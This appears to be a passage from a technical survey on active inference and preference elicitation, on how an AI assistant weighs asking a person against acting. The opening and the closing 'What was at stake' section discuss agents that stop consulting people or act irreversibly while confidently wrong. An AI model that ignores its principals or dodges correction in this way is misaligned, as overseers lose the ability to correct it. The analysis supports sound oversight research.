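At 70 percent, the expected information gain from a question is at most 0.082 nats, even if the assistant starts with no idea what the user wants. With a weighted cost of 0.1, it would never ask. So an agent that thinks a person is unreliable may stop consulting them while it is still very unsure what they want. If it is wrong about their reliability, it will not collect the answers that could correct that mistake.

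Dutta and colleagues tested a simplified version of the rule on a writing task. A simulated user wanted a product description in a particular tone, length and format, and the program could ask about each before a language model wrote the text. The first question took 24 tokens, the second 48 and the third 72. The program divided its uncertainty about each attribute by the number of tokens the question would take, and stopped asking when the result fell below a threshold. With the best settings, which allowed two questions, 9 of 24 new descriptions passed an automatic check, compared with 1 of 24 when the program asked nothing. Average token use roughly doubled, from about 112 to 219 per task.

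The comparison shows that a few questions can be worth asking. But the answers were always truthful and the simulated user never lost patience, so the test leaves out most of what makes it hard to decide how heavily to penalize a question. The experimenters also multiplied the program's uncertainty by hand-chosen weights of 1.0 for format, 0.6 for length and 0.25 for tone. The automatic check ignored tone, so questions about tone would make no difference to the result, but information gain alone could not have reflected that.

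### How much weight curiosity gets

Dutta and colleagues put a price on the question. Another option is to change how much the agent values information, by multiplying the epistemic term by a weight β:

G(x) = − E[ ln P(o | C) ] − β I(θ; o | x)

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, call β the degree of curiosity and describe it as an exchange rate between learning and getting good results. To derive it, they let h(o) measure how undesirable an observation o is, and make the agent's preferences proportional to e to the power of −h(o)/β, so the preferences get sharper as β gets smaller. Multiplying the expected free energy by β then gives, apart from a constant, the expected value of h(o) minus β times the information gain. Setting the weight on information gain is therefore the same operation as changing the sharpness of the preferences. Wei likewise shows that if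 a designer sharpens the preferences by a factor λ, the weight on information falls to 1/λ.

A designer who specifies preferences therefore also sets the agent's curiosity, perhaps without intending to. The 0.05 assigned to "displeased" determines how much displeasure the assistant will risk for a nat of information, even though it reads like a statement about the user's feelings.

For the file assistant planning one step ahead, raising β favours archiving the folder over asking, because archiving it and seeing the reaction is more informative. With the milder preferences, the assistant prefers asking only if β is below 0.70, and with the stronger dislike of displeasing the user, only if β is below 2.70. If it saw a reaction only half the time, archiving would no longer be the more informative option, and a higher β would favour asking.

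Too much weight on the epistemic term can also make an agent collect information it has no use for. Wei warns that the term can leave an agent "distracted" from its task unless the preferences are strong enough to outweigh it. The risk remains when the agent plans recursively. Such an agent already values information because it leads to better choices later, and the epistemic term rewards the same information again for its own sake. Friston and colleagues' three-ball agent does something similar when it works out the correct colour and then looks at the remaining ball, which can't affect its choice. That agent isn't penalised for looking, but a person might reasonably object to an assistant that keeps asking about things that make no difference.

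No single value of β seems to work everywhere. In *Pragmatic Curiosity*, Li and colleagues simulated three tasks in which an agent places sensors before making a decision, such as where to send a response team. The best fixed β was 0.1 in one task, 0 in another and 5 in the third. The score also included the expected improvement in the decision, so the result of 0 means that rewarding information for its own sake did not help in that task.

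They propose adjusting the weight β during the task. Their schedule estimates how large β must be for information gain to compete with cost, then reduces β as the agent's uncertainty falls. This adaptive schedule came within 5 percent of the best result in 44 percent of the settings they tried, compared with 20 percent for fixed weights.

When the agent must also learn what someone prefers, Li and colleagues use two weights, one for learning what its actions lead to and one for learning how the person values the results. A designer could therefore make an assistant more curious about its user without making it more curious about everything else.

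### What sufficient curiosity guarantees

In *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026), Li, Parashar and colleagues ask when an agent of this kind will both learn the truth and perform well. They prove two results, which share a condition they call sufficient curiosity. At every step,

β ≥ min over x of E[ h(o) ] / I(θ; o | x)

where h(o) is never negative. In other words, there must be at least one action whose weighted information gain covers its expected cost.

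If we measure h from the best reaction, so that it is zero when the user is pleased, the file assistant with the milder preferences needs a β of at least 1.22 to be sufficiently curious in Li and colleagues' sense. The ordinary expected free energy has a β of 1, which is too low. Archiving at once sets the 1.22 threshold, and an assistant with that β would archive at once, so an agent can be sufficiently curious without asking anyone anything. With the stronger dislike of displeasing the user, the threshold is 1.36 and the assistant asks.

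The first result is about learning. The hidden quantity must take discrete values, and the agent's initial uncertainty H₀ must be finite. The wrong hypotheses must also predict a higher cost than the true one, by an average of at least A, for the actions the agent takes. The expected probability that the agent still gives to wrong hypotheses then falls to ε within

T = β H₀ / (A ε)

steps, where β is the largest weight used and A the smallest gap. The proof bounds an average over the T steps, so strictly it shows that the error is this low at some step up to T, not that it stays low afterwards.

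The condition on A is a problem for questions because it measures how well an observation separates the hypotheses by the difference in expected cost, not by what the observation reveals. When the file assistant asks, the user's reaction is neutral whatever theta is, so the expected cost is the same under both hypotheses. A is then zero, and the formula gives an infinite number of steps. The assistant would still learn a good deal from the answer, but the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that learns from answers it has no preference between.

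The second result limits the agent's total regret, which is how far its results fall short of the best available, added up over time. It assumes that a Gaussian process (a standard statistical model of an unknown smooth function) describes how actions lead to results, that observations have Gaussian noise, and that small changes in a result cause only small changes in regret. It also assumes that the agent's own measure of cost, h, differs from the true regret by at most B at each step. If the agent is curious enough, then with high probability its total regret stays below the sum of three terms. The first is β times the most information that T observations could provide. The second grows with the square root of T times that quantity, and the third is the sum of the Bs over all steps.

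Because β multiplies the first term and also appears in the formula for T, excessive curiosity loosens both guarantees. Simulations suggest that it also makes the agent do worse, which a looser upper limit alone doesn't prove. In a test with six hidden states, the agent failed to learn reliably when β was too small. In a second test, once β was large enough, raising it further only added regret. When the agent monitored chemical plumes, it needed a larger β in tasks where sensor readings were less informative about what it was estimating, but too large a β made its estimates worse. Each result averages only a few runs, and none of the tests involved a person.

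The third term in the regret limit matters most for an agent serving people. B is the gap between what the agent counts as a bad result and what is actually bad for the person. In the simulations, regret levelled off if this gap shrank over time, but kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of steps if the gap stayed constant. The file assistant has such a gap, which a larger β doesn't close, if it prefers a pleased user and the user is pleased only because they haven't yet noticed that the files are gone.

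## Active inference systems that learn from people's answers

The file assistant is only an example, but a few working systems use expected free energy to choose what to present to a person next. The most developed of them tunes hearing aids.

### A hearing aid that proposes settings

A hearing aid's settings determine, for example, how much it amplifies speech and how much background noise it lets through. The best settings depend on the wearer's hearing, taste and surroundings. An audiologist usually chooses them in a clinic, and isn't there when the wearer can't follow a conversation in a restaurant. *A Probabilistic Modeling Approach to Hearing Loss Compensation* (van de Laar and de Vries, 2016) proposed a software agent that tunes the hearing aid on the spot. The agent sent new settings after negative feedback, and updated its estimate of the wearer's preferred settings after positive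 feedback.

Podusenko, van Erp and colleagues (2022), in *AIDA*, described an active inference agent for the same job. A wearer who can't hear a friend taps a watch, and AIDA immediately sends a new setting. The designers didn't want the friend to notice this exchange, so the wearer can only approve, disapprove or do nothing.

AIDA represents the wearer's taste as an unknown function v, which gives every setting u a number. The probability that the wearer approves of a setting is

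P(r = 1 | u, v) = Φ(v(u))

Here r is the appraisal, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A v of 0 gives 0.5, and a v of −2 gives 0.02. AIDA's prior over v is a Gaussian process, under which similar settings probably have similar values. A complaint about one setting therefore also lowers the estimated values of similar settings. This combination is called a Gaussian process classifier. AIDA keeps a separate one for each kind of surroundings, such as a bar or a train station, because the wearer may want different things in each.

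The function v corresponds to theta, and AIDA has a fixed prior preference for approval. It calculates the expected free energy of each setting on a grid and sends the setting with the lowest value.

In this design the agent asks by proposing a setting, and Podusenko and colleagues call past proposals "queries". A file assistant that worked this way would always archive or delete the folder and then watch how the user reacts. This is a sensible way to tune a hearing aid, because the wearer notices a bad setting at once and can get rid of it with another tap.

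The wearer starts the exchange with AIDA by complaining, and AIDA chooses only what to try next. So even if AIDA worked perfectly, it wouldn't show that expected free energy leads an agent to approach a person who has said nothing.

### Tests on a simulated wearer

Podusenko and colleagues tested the tuning on a simulated user with two settings, one for the loudness of speech and one for the loudness of noise, each between 0 and 1. The user's ideal was 0.8 for speech and 0.2 for noise, and the chance of approval fell with distance from that point. AIDA's first proposal was random. They followed one run of 80 trials in detail:

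| Trials | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | The user disapproved every time, and AIDA's model came to rate all settings as poor |
| 6–15 | AIDA tried new regions, still without success |
| 16 | The user approved for the first time |
| 17–40 | AIDA searched nearby and got mixed appraisals |
| 41–80 | AIDA mostly proposed settings it already expected the user to like |

The false start came from AIDA's initial assumption that even settings half the range apart were fairly similar, so a handful of complaints counted against every setting. AIDA re-estimates this similarity every five trials, and after the first re-estimate the untried settings looked promising again.

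In 80 runs with different first proposals, AIDA received at least one approval in 66, or 82.5 percent. In those runs the first approval took 37.8 trials on average, with a median of 29.5. A typical wearer would therefore reject more than 25 proposals in a row before hearing a good one, even though AIDA's designers wanted to spare wearers an "endless loop" of disapproval. The test also had only two settings to tune. Podusenko and colleagues point out that ten settings with five values each would give about 10 million combinations.

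The paper does not compare AIDA with a simpler search, but we can estimate how random proposals would have done. The formula for the simulated user contains a constant of 0.004. Taken literally, it would make the user approve of almost every setting. If it is meant as a squared width, which fits the long runs of disapproval, the user would approve of a random setting about 1.7 percent of the time. Random proposals would then get an approval within 80 trials in about 75 percent of runs, and the median successful run would take about 27 trials. On this reading, AIDA was hardly better than chance at finding a first good setting. Its advantage came afterwards, when it stayed near that setting and refined it, which random proposals would not do.

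Information gain may also have had little influence on AIDA's search. Even while AIDA was exploring, its plotted scores differed by more than 10 nats between settings, but a yes-or-no appraisal can carry at most 0.69 nats of information, so nearly all of the difference must come from the preference for approval. When AIDA appeared to explore, it seems to have been mostly avoiding settings similar to those the user had rejected, although information gain could still decide between settings that looked equally good. A version without the epistemic term might have behaved much the same, but Podusenko and colleagues did not test one.

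The simulated user was also more helpful than a real wearer would be, because it appraised every proposal. Podusenko and colleagues expect real wearers to respond only occasionally, and to say nothing when they are happy. AIDA records silence as a missing value, so it learns from a wearer's complaint but not from their silence after it finds a good setting. It could end up with many examples of settings the wearer dislikes and very few of settings they like.

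No real wearers took part. Podusenko and colleagues say that a proper evaluation would need a randomised controlled trial, and that their software was too slow for one. They published a web demonstration in which visitors listen to sentences in background noise and press thumbs up or thumbs down, but they report no results from it. In the demonstration, AIDA sends a new setting after either button, so visitors may immediately lose a setting they approve of. Similarly, none of the 80 simulated agents got only approvals after finding the right region, because AIDA sometimes tries a worse setting to learn more.

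### The 2026 hearing-aid model

Hidalgo-Araya, Trésor and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Generative Model for Spectral Speech Enhancement*, presented a successor, AIDA-2. It has a filter bank, a model that separates speech from noise, a model of the surroundings and a model of the wearer. The wearer model affects the sound through a single kind of control value. In each frequency band, the hearing aid lets through a share

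σ(ξ − b)

of the sound, where σ is the logistic function, ξ is the logarithm of the ratio of speech to noise, and b is a shift that the system would learn from the wearer's likes and dislikes. If speech and noise are equally strong, the hearing aid lets through half of the band when b is 0 and 27 percent when b is 1. A wearer who finds noise tiring would presumably end up with a higher b.

The wearer model, the part that matters for asking, isn't finished. Hidalgo-Araya and colleagues leave it to a companion paper because they think the way wearers give feedback needs careful research first. They expect people to respond only if responding takes almost no effort and quickly improves the sound. They tested only the sound processing, on recorded speech with added noise. It performed about as well as comparable algorithms, with only 85 parameters, and they designed it to run in real time, which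 the 2022 version could not do.

The two papers disagree about whether to let the wearer compare two settings instead. Podusenko and colleagues thought that comparisons would demand more attention but speed up learning by giving more information per response. Hidalgo-Araya and colleagues say that comparisons strain short-term memory and give little information. A choice between two settings can give at most 0.69 nats, the same as a yes-or-no appraisal. But when a wearer dislikes nearly everything, a "no" is so predictable that it gives very little information. On the estimate above, the simulated user's reaction to a random setting carries less than 0.09 nats. A wearer who dislikes two settings can often still say which is worse, so comparisons seem most useful early in the search, when AIDA struggled most.

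### Questions, searches and tool calls on one list

Dutta and colleagues apply the same score to assistants built on language models. They divide an assistant's options into context actions, which mainly change what it knows, and task actions, which commit it to an output. Asking the user, searching a document and calling a tool are all context actions. The assistant keeps taking context actions until none is worth taking under the stopping rule in the previous section, and then takes the best task action. Asking the user gets no special priority, so the assistant will search instead if a search yields the same information with fewer resources.

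Dutta and colleagues did not test the full list. Their main experiment uses Optimal Question Asking, the version of Twenty Questions mentioned earlier, in which every move is a question. The smaller games use yes-or-no tables of places, cars and animals, with 25 or 100 candidates. The larger games use 100, 200 or 300 invented items described by eight attributes, such as colour, shape and material, with up to five values each. The model asks about one attribute per turn. Since all the candidates are equally likely at the start and every answer is correct, the remaining uncertainty is exactly the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates left.

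The simplicity of the game makes it possible to calculate the best possible strategy. For a set C of remaining candidates, the lowest average number of further questions is

V(C) = min over questions of [ 1 + Σ (|C_a| / |C|) × V(C_a) ]

where C_a is the set of candidates left after answer a, and V is zero once only one candidate remains. With three candidates and questions that each single out one of them, the result is 1 + (2/3) × 1, or 1.67 questions. The calculation starts from small sets like this one and works up to the full table.

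The seven language models that fell short of this optimum date from 2025. Stronger models have appeared since, so the gap may have shrunk. Dutta and colleagues also switched off tools, and an assistant that can run code could filter the table exactly or even calculate the best strategy.

The models in this benchmark were not active inference agents, and no people answered their questions. Each model chose its questions in its own way, and the benchmark used expected information gain only as a measure, so the results can't show that expected free energy makes a system ask questions.

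The study of clarifying before writing, described in the previous section, is closer to the file assistant because the program could write without asking. But its result is weaker evidence for information gain, because the program was equally uncertain about tone, length and format, with one bit of entropy each, and the penalty for a question depended only on how many it had already asked. Only the hand-chosen weights distinguished the three questions. With the best settings, these weights make the program ask about format and then length in every task, as a fixed questionnaire would.

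The simulated user always answered truthfully, so after two questions the program had identified both style choices that the check tested. The 15 failures must therefore have come from the writing. The check also required certain exact phrases and a length within set limits, and the language model often missed one of these requirements even with the right instructions.

Dutta and colleagues warn that a system that asks efficient questions could be good at extracting sensitive details from people.

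### Live experiments on 200 people

*Active Inference with People* used expected free energy to choose general-knowledge questions for 200 participants recruited online. The system updated its model and chose a new question after each reply, fast enough for a live experiment.

The aim of the first experiment was to measure how much each participant knew with as few questions as possible. The model gives a correct answer the probability

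1 / (1 + exp(−(k − d)))

where k is the participant's knowledge and d is the difficulty of the question. Both were unknown at first, and the system learned the difficulties from earlier participants. It stopped when no remaining question had an expected information gain of at least 0.04 nats.

Participants answered 9.9 questions on average instead of the full 15. To check how much information the shorter test lost, the researchers replayed the method on existing data from people who had answered all 15. It used 9.6 questions on average and kept 96 percent of the information about each person's knowledge, more than the same number of randomly chosen questions kept. The system mostly skipped questions that were too easy or too hard for nearly everyone.

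This is good evidence that expected information gain can save people's time, but not evidence for active inference in particular, because the system had no preferences between answers. Its score was therefore just Lindley's measure, and *Active Inference with People* describes this case as identical to ordinary Bayesian adaptive design.

In the second experiment, the system looked for the history questions that best separated participants with a college education from those without. Each participant answered five questions. This experiment added a preference for results in which a graduate answered correctly or a non-graduate answered wrongly, and a parameter γ set its strength. Early on, the system tried many questions to learn about them, and later it concentrated on the ones that separated the groups well.

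In simulations based on answers from 200 further participants, the method identified the best question up to three times as often as an even allocation did. It performed about as well as Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, and sometimes better. However, its success depended on γ, which the researchers had to choose in advance. The comparison with Thompson sampling was also a little uneven, because the active inference system took each participant's education into account when choosing a question and the version of Thompson sampling they used did not.

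Neither experiment involved the participants' own wishes. The system learned what people knew, and the preference in the second experiment was the researchers'. The most useful lesson for an assistant may be the advice in *Active Inference with People* to record the probability of each possible answer before the participant gives it, so that researchers can see during the experiment if the model predicts badly. An assistant could check its model of a user in the same way, but this wouldn't reveal the kind of error discussed earlier, where two explanations predict the same answers.

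### Robots that ask for help

Some robots ask people for help, but the closest recent examples use other objectives. In *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025), a robot estimates how uncertain it would still be about its next movement after each kind of human input, with a penalty for inputs that demand more of the person. This is close to epistemic value, but the uncertainty is about what the robot should do, and the robot has no separate model of what the person wants. In a user study, the robot could complete its tasks with very little human feedback.

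In *PACT* (2026), a robot helps the same person over several days. It guesses what the person intends and what help they need, then decides whether to ask about either before acting. A fixed budget limits how often it can ask. This produces questions more directly than relying on curiosity does, because the designers built a component solely to decide whether to ask.

The survey of human-computer interaction by Murray-Smith and colleagues is a theory paper "without implementations, evaluations or results". The counselling system in *Know You Before You Speak* chooses its replies using a form of expected free energy, but its clients were simulated.

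### What was at stake

These systems provide reasonable evidence that agents can use expected free energy to choose useful queries when the task is small and the model of the person is roughly right. The evidence from real people is good but limited to quizzes. The one active inference agent designed to learn a person's taste has been tested only on a simulated user.

None of the experiments tested whether an agent would defer to a person by giving up a plan it rates highly when the person objects. A wrong choice resulted in a few seconds of bad sound, a wasted quiz question or a badly formatted product description. The people and simulated users also had no way to forbid anything. AIDA's wearer can reject a setting, but AIDA then tries another, and it has no goal of its own that conflicts with the wearer's approval.

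In a more telling experiment, the agent could take an action that it expects to be right but can't undo, such as deleting the folder, and the person would be slow to reply. The agent would also have another source of information, so that asking isn't the only way to learn. The experimenters could then see whether it asks, waits for the answer, and stops when told to. They would need to include cases where the agent is confidently wrong, because such an agent has little reason to ask and is hard to correct.

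## Active preference elicitation: which question is worth asking

Decision analysts, computer scientists and roboticists were calculating which questions to ask people long before anyone suggested using active inference to do it. In their field, active preference elicitation, a typical system keeps a probability distribution over theta and a model of how people's answers depend on theta. It scores the possible questions, asks the one with the best score and updates its distribution by Bayes' rule. The file assistant does the same. The main difference is that an elicitation system exists to ask questions, so it only has to choose the next question and decide when to stop, while an active inference agent also has to weigh asking against acting.

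### Information gain about preferences

One common rule is already familiar. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, describe a system that learns from comparisons between pairs of items. A person prefers item u to item v with probability Φ(f(u) − f(v)), where f is an unknown function that gives every item a value. (AIDA, the hearing-aid agent, uses the same kind of model for single settings.) The system asks about the pair with the highest expected information gain, which it calculates as

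I(θ; a | q) = H(a | q) − E[ H(a | θ, q) ]

The first term is the entropy of the predicted answer, and the second is its ambiguity. A question therefore scores well if the system can't predict the answer but could do so confidently if it knew theta. For the question of whether to archive or delete the folder, with a belief of 0.7 in "archive" and answers that match theta 90 percent of the time, the two terms are 0.641 and 0.325 nats, and their difference is 0.316, as before. This form is often easier to compute because a question has only a few possible answers, while theta can have infinitely many values.

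Expected free energy reduces to the same rule when the agent has no preference between the answers, as in the general-knowledge quiz. If every question has n possible answers, each with a preferred probability of 1/n, the score is

G(q) = ln n − I(θ; a | q)

The lowest score therefore goes to the most informative question, which Dutta and colleagues prove for any constant preferences.

### Questions that people can answer

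Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, compared information gain with a rival rule called volume removal, which Sadigh and colleagues had used in 2017. In both cases a robot shows a person two possible movements and asks which is better. Theta is a set of weights on features such as speed and distance from obstacles. Volume removal aims to rule out as many candidate weights as possible with each answer, and its score amounts to

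1 − Σ P(a | q)²

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The score is highest when all the answers are equally likely, whatever the reason. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options gets the top score. If the file assistant asked the user to choose between two identical ways of archiving the folder, volume removal would give the question 0.5, compared with 0.449 for "archive or delete?". Information gain gives them 0 and 0.316 nats.

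In practice, the search for the best question usually avoids identical options, but it can still produce questions that are too hard. A robot that knows only that a person's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second might ask them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The second term of information gain penalises such a question because even someone with a definite preference would often answer it wrongly.

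Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on 15 people in two simulated tasks and on 12 people with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them. The groups were small, but the results are direct evidence that information gain, which drives an active inference agent's curiosity, can also produce questions that suit people. Producing such questions requires a reasonable model of which questions people find hard.

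They also derived a stopping rule, in which the robot subtracts a cost from each question's information gain and stops asking when the highest result is negative. Dutta and colleagues derived essentially the same rule for active inference seven years later. Bıyık and colleagues prove that planning further ahead would not change the decision to stop, because if no single question is worth its cost, no series of questions is either. Their proof assumes that the answers are independent once theta is known. This assumption fails for the user with the mistaken belief about the server, because the same mistake affects several answers.

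Information gain can also produce questions that are easy to answer but strange. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a driving simulation. The person chose between a car that repeatedly crashes into another and a car that leaves the road and drives backwards. The answer would reveal how much the person cares about collisions compared with staying on the road, but no driver would want either. Katz and colleagues therefore let their system show only movements that would be best under some plausible theta.

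### The decision value of an answer

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, proposed in 1966 to value information by how much it improves a decision. For a question to a person, this decision value is

V(q) = E[ max over x of E[ U(x, θ) | a ] ] − max over x of E[ U(x, θ) ]

U(x, θ) measures how good action x is for a person with preferences θ. The value of a question is the U the agent expects if it asks and then takes the best action given the answer, minus the U it expects if it acts now. In the 2000s, Craig Boutilier applied this approach to preference elicitation and treated a series of questions as one planning problem.

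Suppose the result is 1 if the file assistant does what the user wants and 0 if it doesn't. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to "archive", so if it acts now, it has a 70 percent chance of being right. If it asks first, it will do whatever the user says and be right 90 percent of the time. The decision value of the question is the difference, 0.2.

If the assistant's belief starts at 0.95, the answer "archive" raises it to 0.994, and "delete" lowers it to 0.68. The assistant archives the folder either way, so the question has zero decision value even though its expected information gain is 0.080 nats.

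| Belief in "archive" | Information gain (nats) | Decision value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.368 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.316 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.146 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.017 | 0 |

The decision value reaches zero at 0.9 because the assistant is then as sure of its own guess as it would be of the user's answer.

Information gain also doesn't measure how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that wrongly deleting the folder carries a loss of 10 and wrongly archiving it a loss of 1. If the assistant is 95 percent sure that the user wants an archive, no single answer would change what it does. If it is 95 percent sure that the user wants deletion, the answer "archive" would stop it from deleting the folder, and asking lowers its expected loss from 0.5 to 0.145. The information gain is 0.080 nats in both cases. For an action that can't be undone, the decision value seems a much better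 guide to when an agent should check with a person.

### Pointless questions and how to avoid them

Even an active inference agent that plans what it will do after getting an answer can ask a question when no answer would change its action, because the epistemic term rewards information for its own sake.

With a belief of 0.95, two moves and the milder preferences from before, the file assistant can ask and then archive, or archive and then wait. If it is sure to see the user's reaction, the two plans score the same, because the reaction will reveal everything the answer could. If it expects to see a reaction only half the time, asking first scores 0.04 nats better, so the assistant asks the user what to do and then archives the folder whatever the user says. A slight penalty for bothering the user would remove this margin, while giving curiosity more weight would increase it in proportion.

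The usual reply is to limit which unknowns the agent seeks information about. Houlsby and colleagues divide the unknowns into parameters of interest and "nuisance" parameters, and measure information gain only about the former. *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison* (Ignatenko, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2021) draws the same distinction for hearing aids, where the wearer's best setting is the parameter of interest and the wearer's sensitivity to small changes is a nuisance parameter.

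A designer can go further and score each question by its information gain about the best action, x*, which is I(x*; a | q). Suppose the file assistant also doesn't know whether the user prefers files sorted by name or by date, and this preference doesn't affect what it should do with the old folder. If the two sorting preferences are equally likely, asking about them has an information gain of 0.368 nats about theta as a whole, compared with 0.316 for "archive or delete?", but zero information gain about the best action.

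This change removes questions about irrelevant details, but not the question at 0.95. In that case, archiving is the best action exactly when the user wants it, so an answer gives as much information about the best action as about the user's preference, and the information gain is still 0.080 nats.

To remove that question too, the designer needs a rule based on decisions. Dutta and colleagues give one in terms of Bayes risk, R(Q), which is the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve under the belief Q. The agent should ask when

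R(Q) − E[ R(Q after the answer) ] > λ c(q)

The left side is Howard's decision value with losses in place of gains, and the right side is the weighted cost of the question. At 0.95, the left side is zero and the assistant doesn't ask.

Dutta and colleagues also show when the two approaches agree. Suppose the agent's only action is to state a probability for each possible theta, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. The Bayes risk is then the entropy of its belief, and the left side becomes the expected information gain. So information gain is the decision value for a forecaster, who benefits from any improvement in a probability. The file assistant, however, must archive or delete the folder, and most changes in its belief would not change that choice.

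There is still a case for information gain. At 0.95, one answer of "delete" doesn't change the assistant's action, but two independent ones do, because together they raise the probability of deletion to 81 percent. If the assistant may ask a second time after hearing "delete", its chance of doing the right thing rises from 95 to 98.1 percent, and it asks 1.14 questions on average. A rule that considers the decision value of one question at a time would never ask the first, because that question is useful only if a second can follow. Information gain assigns the first question a positive value even on its own.

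Houlsby and colleagues add that a designer may not know in advance which decisions the system will face, or may want it to do well at many of them. For example, an assistant that will look after someone's files for years could ask about sorting now and use the answer next week. The decision value also takes a lot of computation, since the agent has to find the best action for every possible answer to every question it considers.

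### Comparing the rules

Tests of these rules have mostly used simulated people, and which rule comes out best depends partly on what the researchers measure.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, measured a robot's resulting behaviour. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car. The weights varied smoothly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values, because many different weights lead to nearly the same driving. A robot can therefore waste questions distinguishing weights that would make it drive the same way. Their method instead asks the person to compare two paths, each the best under some plausible set of weights, chosen so that following one when the other is right would be the worst mistake. In their simulations, the robot learned good behaviour with fewer questions, and the questions were easier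 to answer because the two paths were clearly different. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar waste, in which a learner seeks precise values for situations that it has already learned to avoid.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer choose a function that measures how similarly two candidate thetas would make the system behave. The system asks the question that it expects will leave the remaining candidates most alike by that measure. They tested this on artificial data, a simulated robot arm that feeds a patient, and Reddit comments, each time requiring the system to apply what it had learned in a new setting. The robot asked its questions with one model of arm and then had to control another, and the text system moved from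 a forum about pets' health to one about philosophy. The new rule beat information gain by up to 85 percent.

That figure is the best case, and the simulated people answered correctly about 95 percent of the time. The rule also doesn't fully solve the problem at 0.95. If two candidates count as alike when they lead to the same action, asking about the folder raises the chance that they agree from 0.905 to 0.929, so the question still has some value.

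There is also evidence for using the decision value directly. It is much easier to calculate when the person compares options and never makes a mistake. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) proves that the system can then simply look for the pair of options with the highest value of

E[ max( U(x₁, θ), U(x₂, θ) ) ]

One rule for choosing which two options to show a person scores each pair by the result the system would expect if the person picked the better option and the system then delivered it. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) extended this rule to larger sets of options and showed that it remains close to optimal when people make some mistakes. In a comparison with up to 150 questions per run, the rule did better than the other methods on all but one test problem. One of those methods maximised information gain about which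 option is best, so reducing that uncertainty was not enough to match the rule's performance. Part of the gap may come from the rough approximations that the information-gain method needs.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared three ways of choosing questions for neural networks that learn an annotator's preferences. Choosing questions by information gain gave the best predictions of people's choices overall, ahead of choosing them by disagreement between models or by plain uncertainty about the answer.

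Dutta and colleagues tried several rules on a task without people, in which a program had up to 400 trials to find the best of six instructions for a language model. The rule based on one-step decision value concentrated the early trials on a few instructions and left others almost untested. The program often learned more at the start when it used information gain about which instruction was best, or a mixture of the two rules. As with the first question at 0.95, a single trial of a neglected option seems worthless, although several might show that it is better.

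A sensible agent would probably use the decision value to judge whether a person's answer matters, and would look more than one question ahead. It doesn't need an epistemic term to do either.

### Clarifying questions by language models

An assistant built on a language model can't list every possible theta, because users can want almost anything. Recent systems therefore use language models to supply the possibilities. Dutta and colleagues cite *BED-LLM*, a 2025 paper by Choudhury and colleagues, as one of several papers that treat a clarifying question as an experiment designed to yield information.

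*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) measures uncertainty by how much language models disagree. Five different models answer the same request, and a program groups the answers by meaning. The uncertainty is the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The program treats a request as unclear if the entropy is at least 0.45. One model giving a different answer is enough, since a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.50 nats. A language model separately judges whether important details are missing, and another settles any conflict between the two signals.

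For an unclear request, the program writes three candidate questions and uses a language model to simulate the user's answers. The five models then respond to the request again, given each answer, and the program keeps the question that reduces the entropy most. Yang and colleagues train a single small model on the resulting examples so that the finished assistant doesn't have to repeat this process for every request.

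Yang and colleagues trained one version of the model on questions selected by entropy reduction and another without that step. The first version's questions addressed the right missing detail more often, at 55 percent versus 43 percent on one test, 72 versus 51 percent on a second, and 62 versus 45 percent on a third. Another language model graded the questions.

The quantity that Yang and colleagues call expected information gain isn't quite that, because they simulate one answer per question instead of averaging over the possible answers. For the file assistant at 0.7, a simulated "archive" would reduce the entropy by 0.426 nats and a simulated "delete" by only 0.102, while the expected reduction is 0.316. At 0.95, a simulated "delete" would increase the entropy by 0.43 nats, so the question would look harmful only because the answer was surprising. Disagreement between models is also an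 imperfect substitute for uncertainty about a person. If all five models predict that the user wants old files deleted, the measured uncertainty is zero, however unusual the user may be.

Deciding when to ask was harder than choosing what to ask. On CLAMBER, a general test of ambiguous requests, the final model was right 65 percent of the time about whether a question was needed. Untrained models scored 53 to 62 percent, but most were small open models that are now well behind the best.

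Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study that decision mathematically. In their model, a user has n yes-or-no preferences about a piece of work, such as a travel plan. Users come from two groups with opposite tastes, and each preference differs from the group's usual one with probability p. The tool asks about k preferences, always gets a correct answer, and guesses the rest. The user's utility is

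U = n − k − B

where B is the number of wrong guesses, so a question costs as much as a mistake.

Suppose n is 10, p is 0.1 and the groups are equally large. If the tool asks nothing, it gets half of the preferences wrong, and the expected utility is 5. One question usually reveals the user's group and raises the expected utility to 7.38, but a second lowers it to 6.56.

If one group contains 90 percent of users, the tool does best on average by asking nothing and giving everyone what the majority likes. The expected utility is then 8.2, compared with 7.38 after one question. But the tool gets only about one in ten of the minority's preferences right. Similarly, if the file assistant doesn't ask because it is 95 percent sure that the user wants to keep the folder, it gets the decision wrong for the one user in twenty who wants it deleted. A question's decision value, averaged over users,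 can be zero even though the question would matter a great deal to a few of them.

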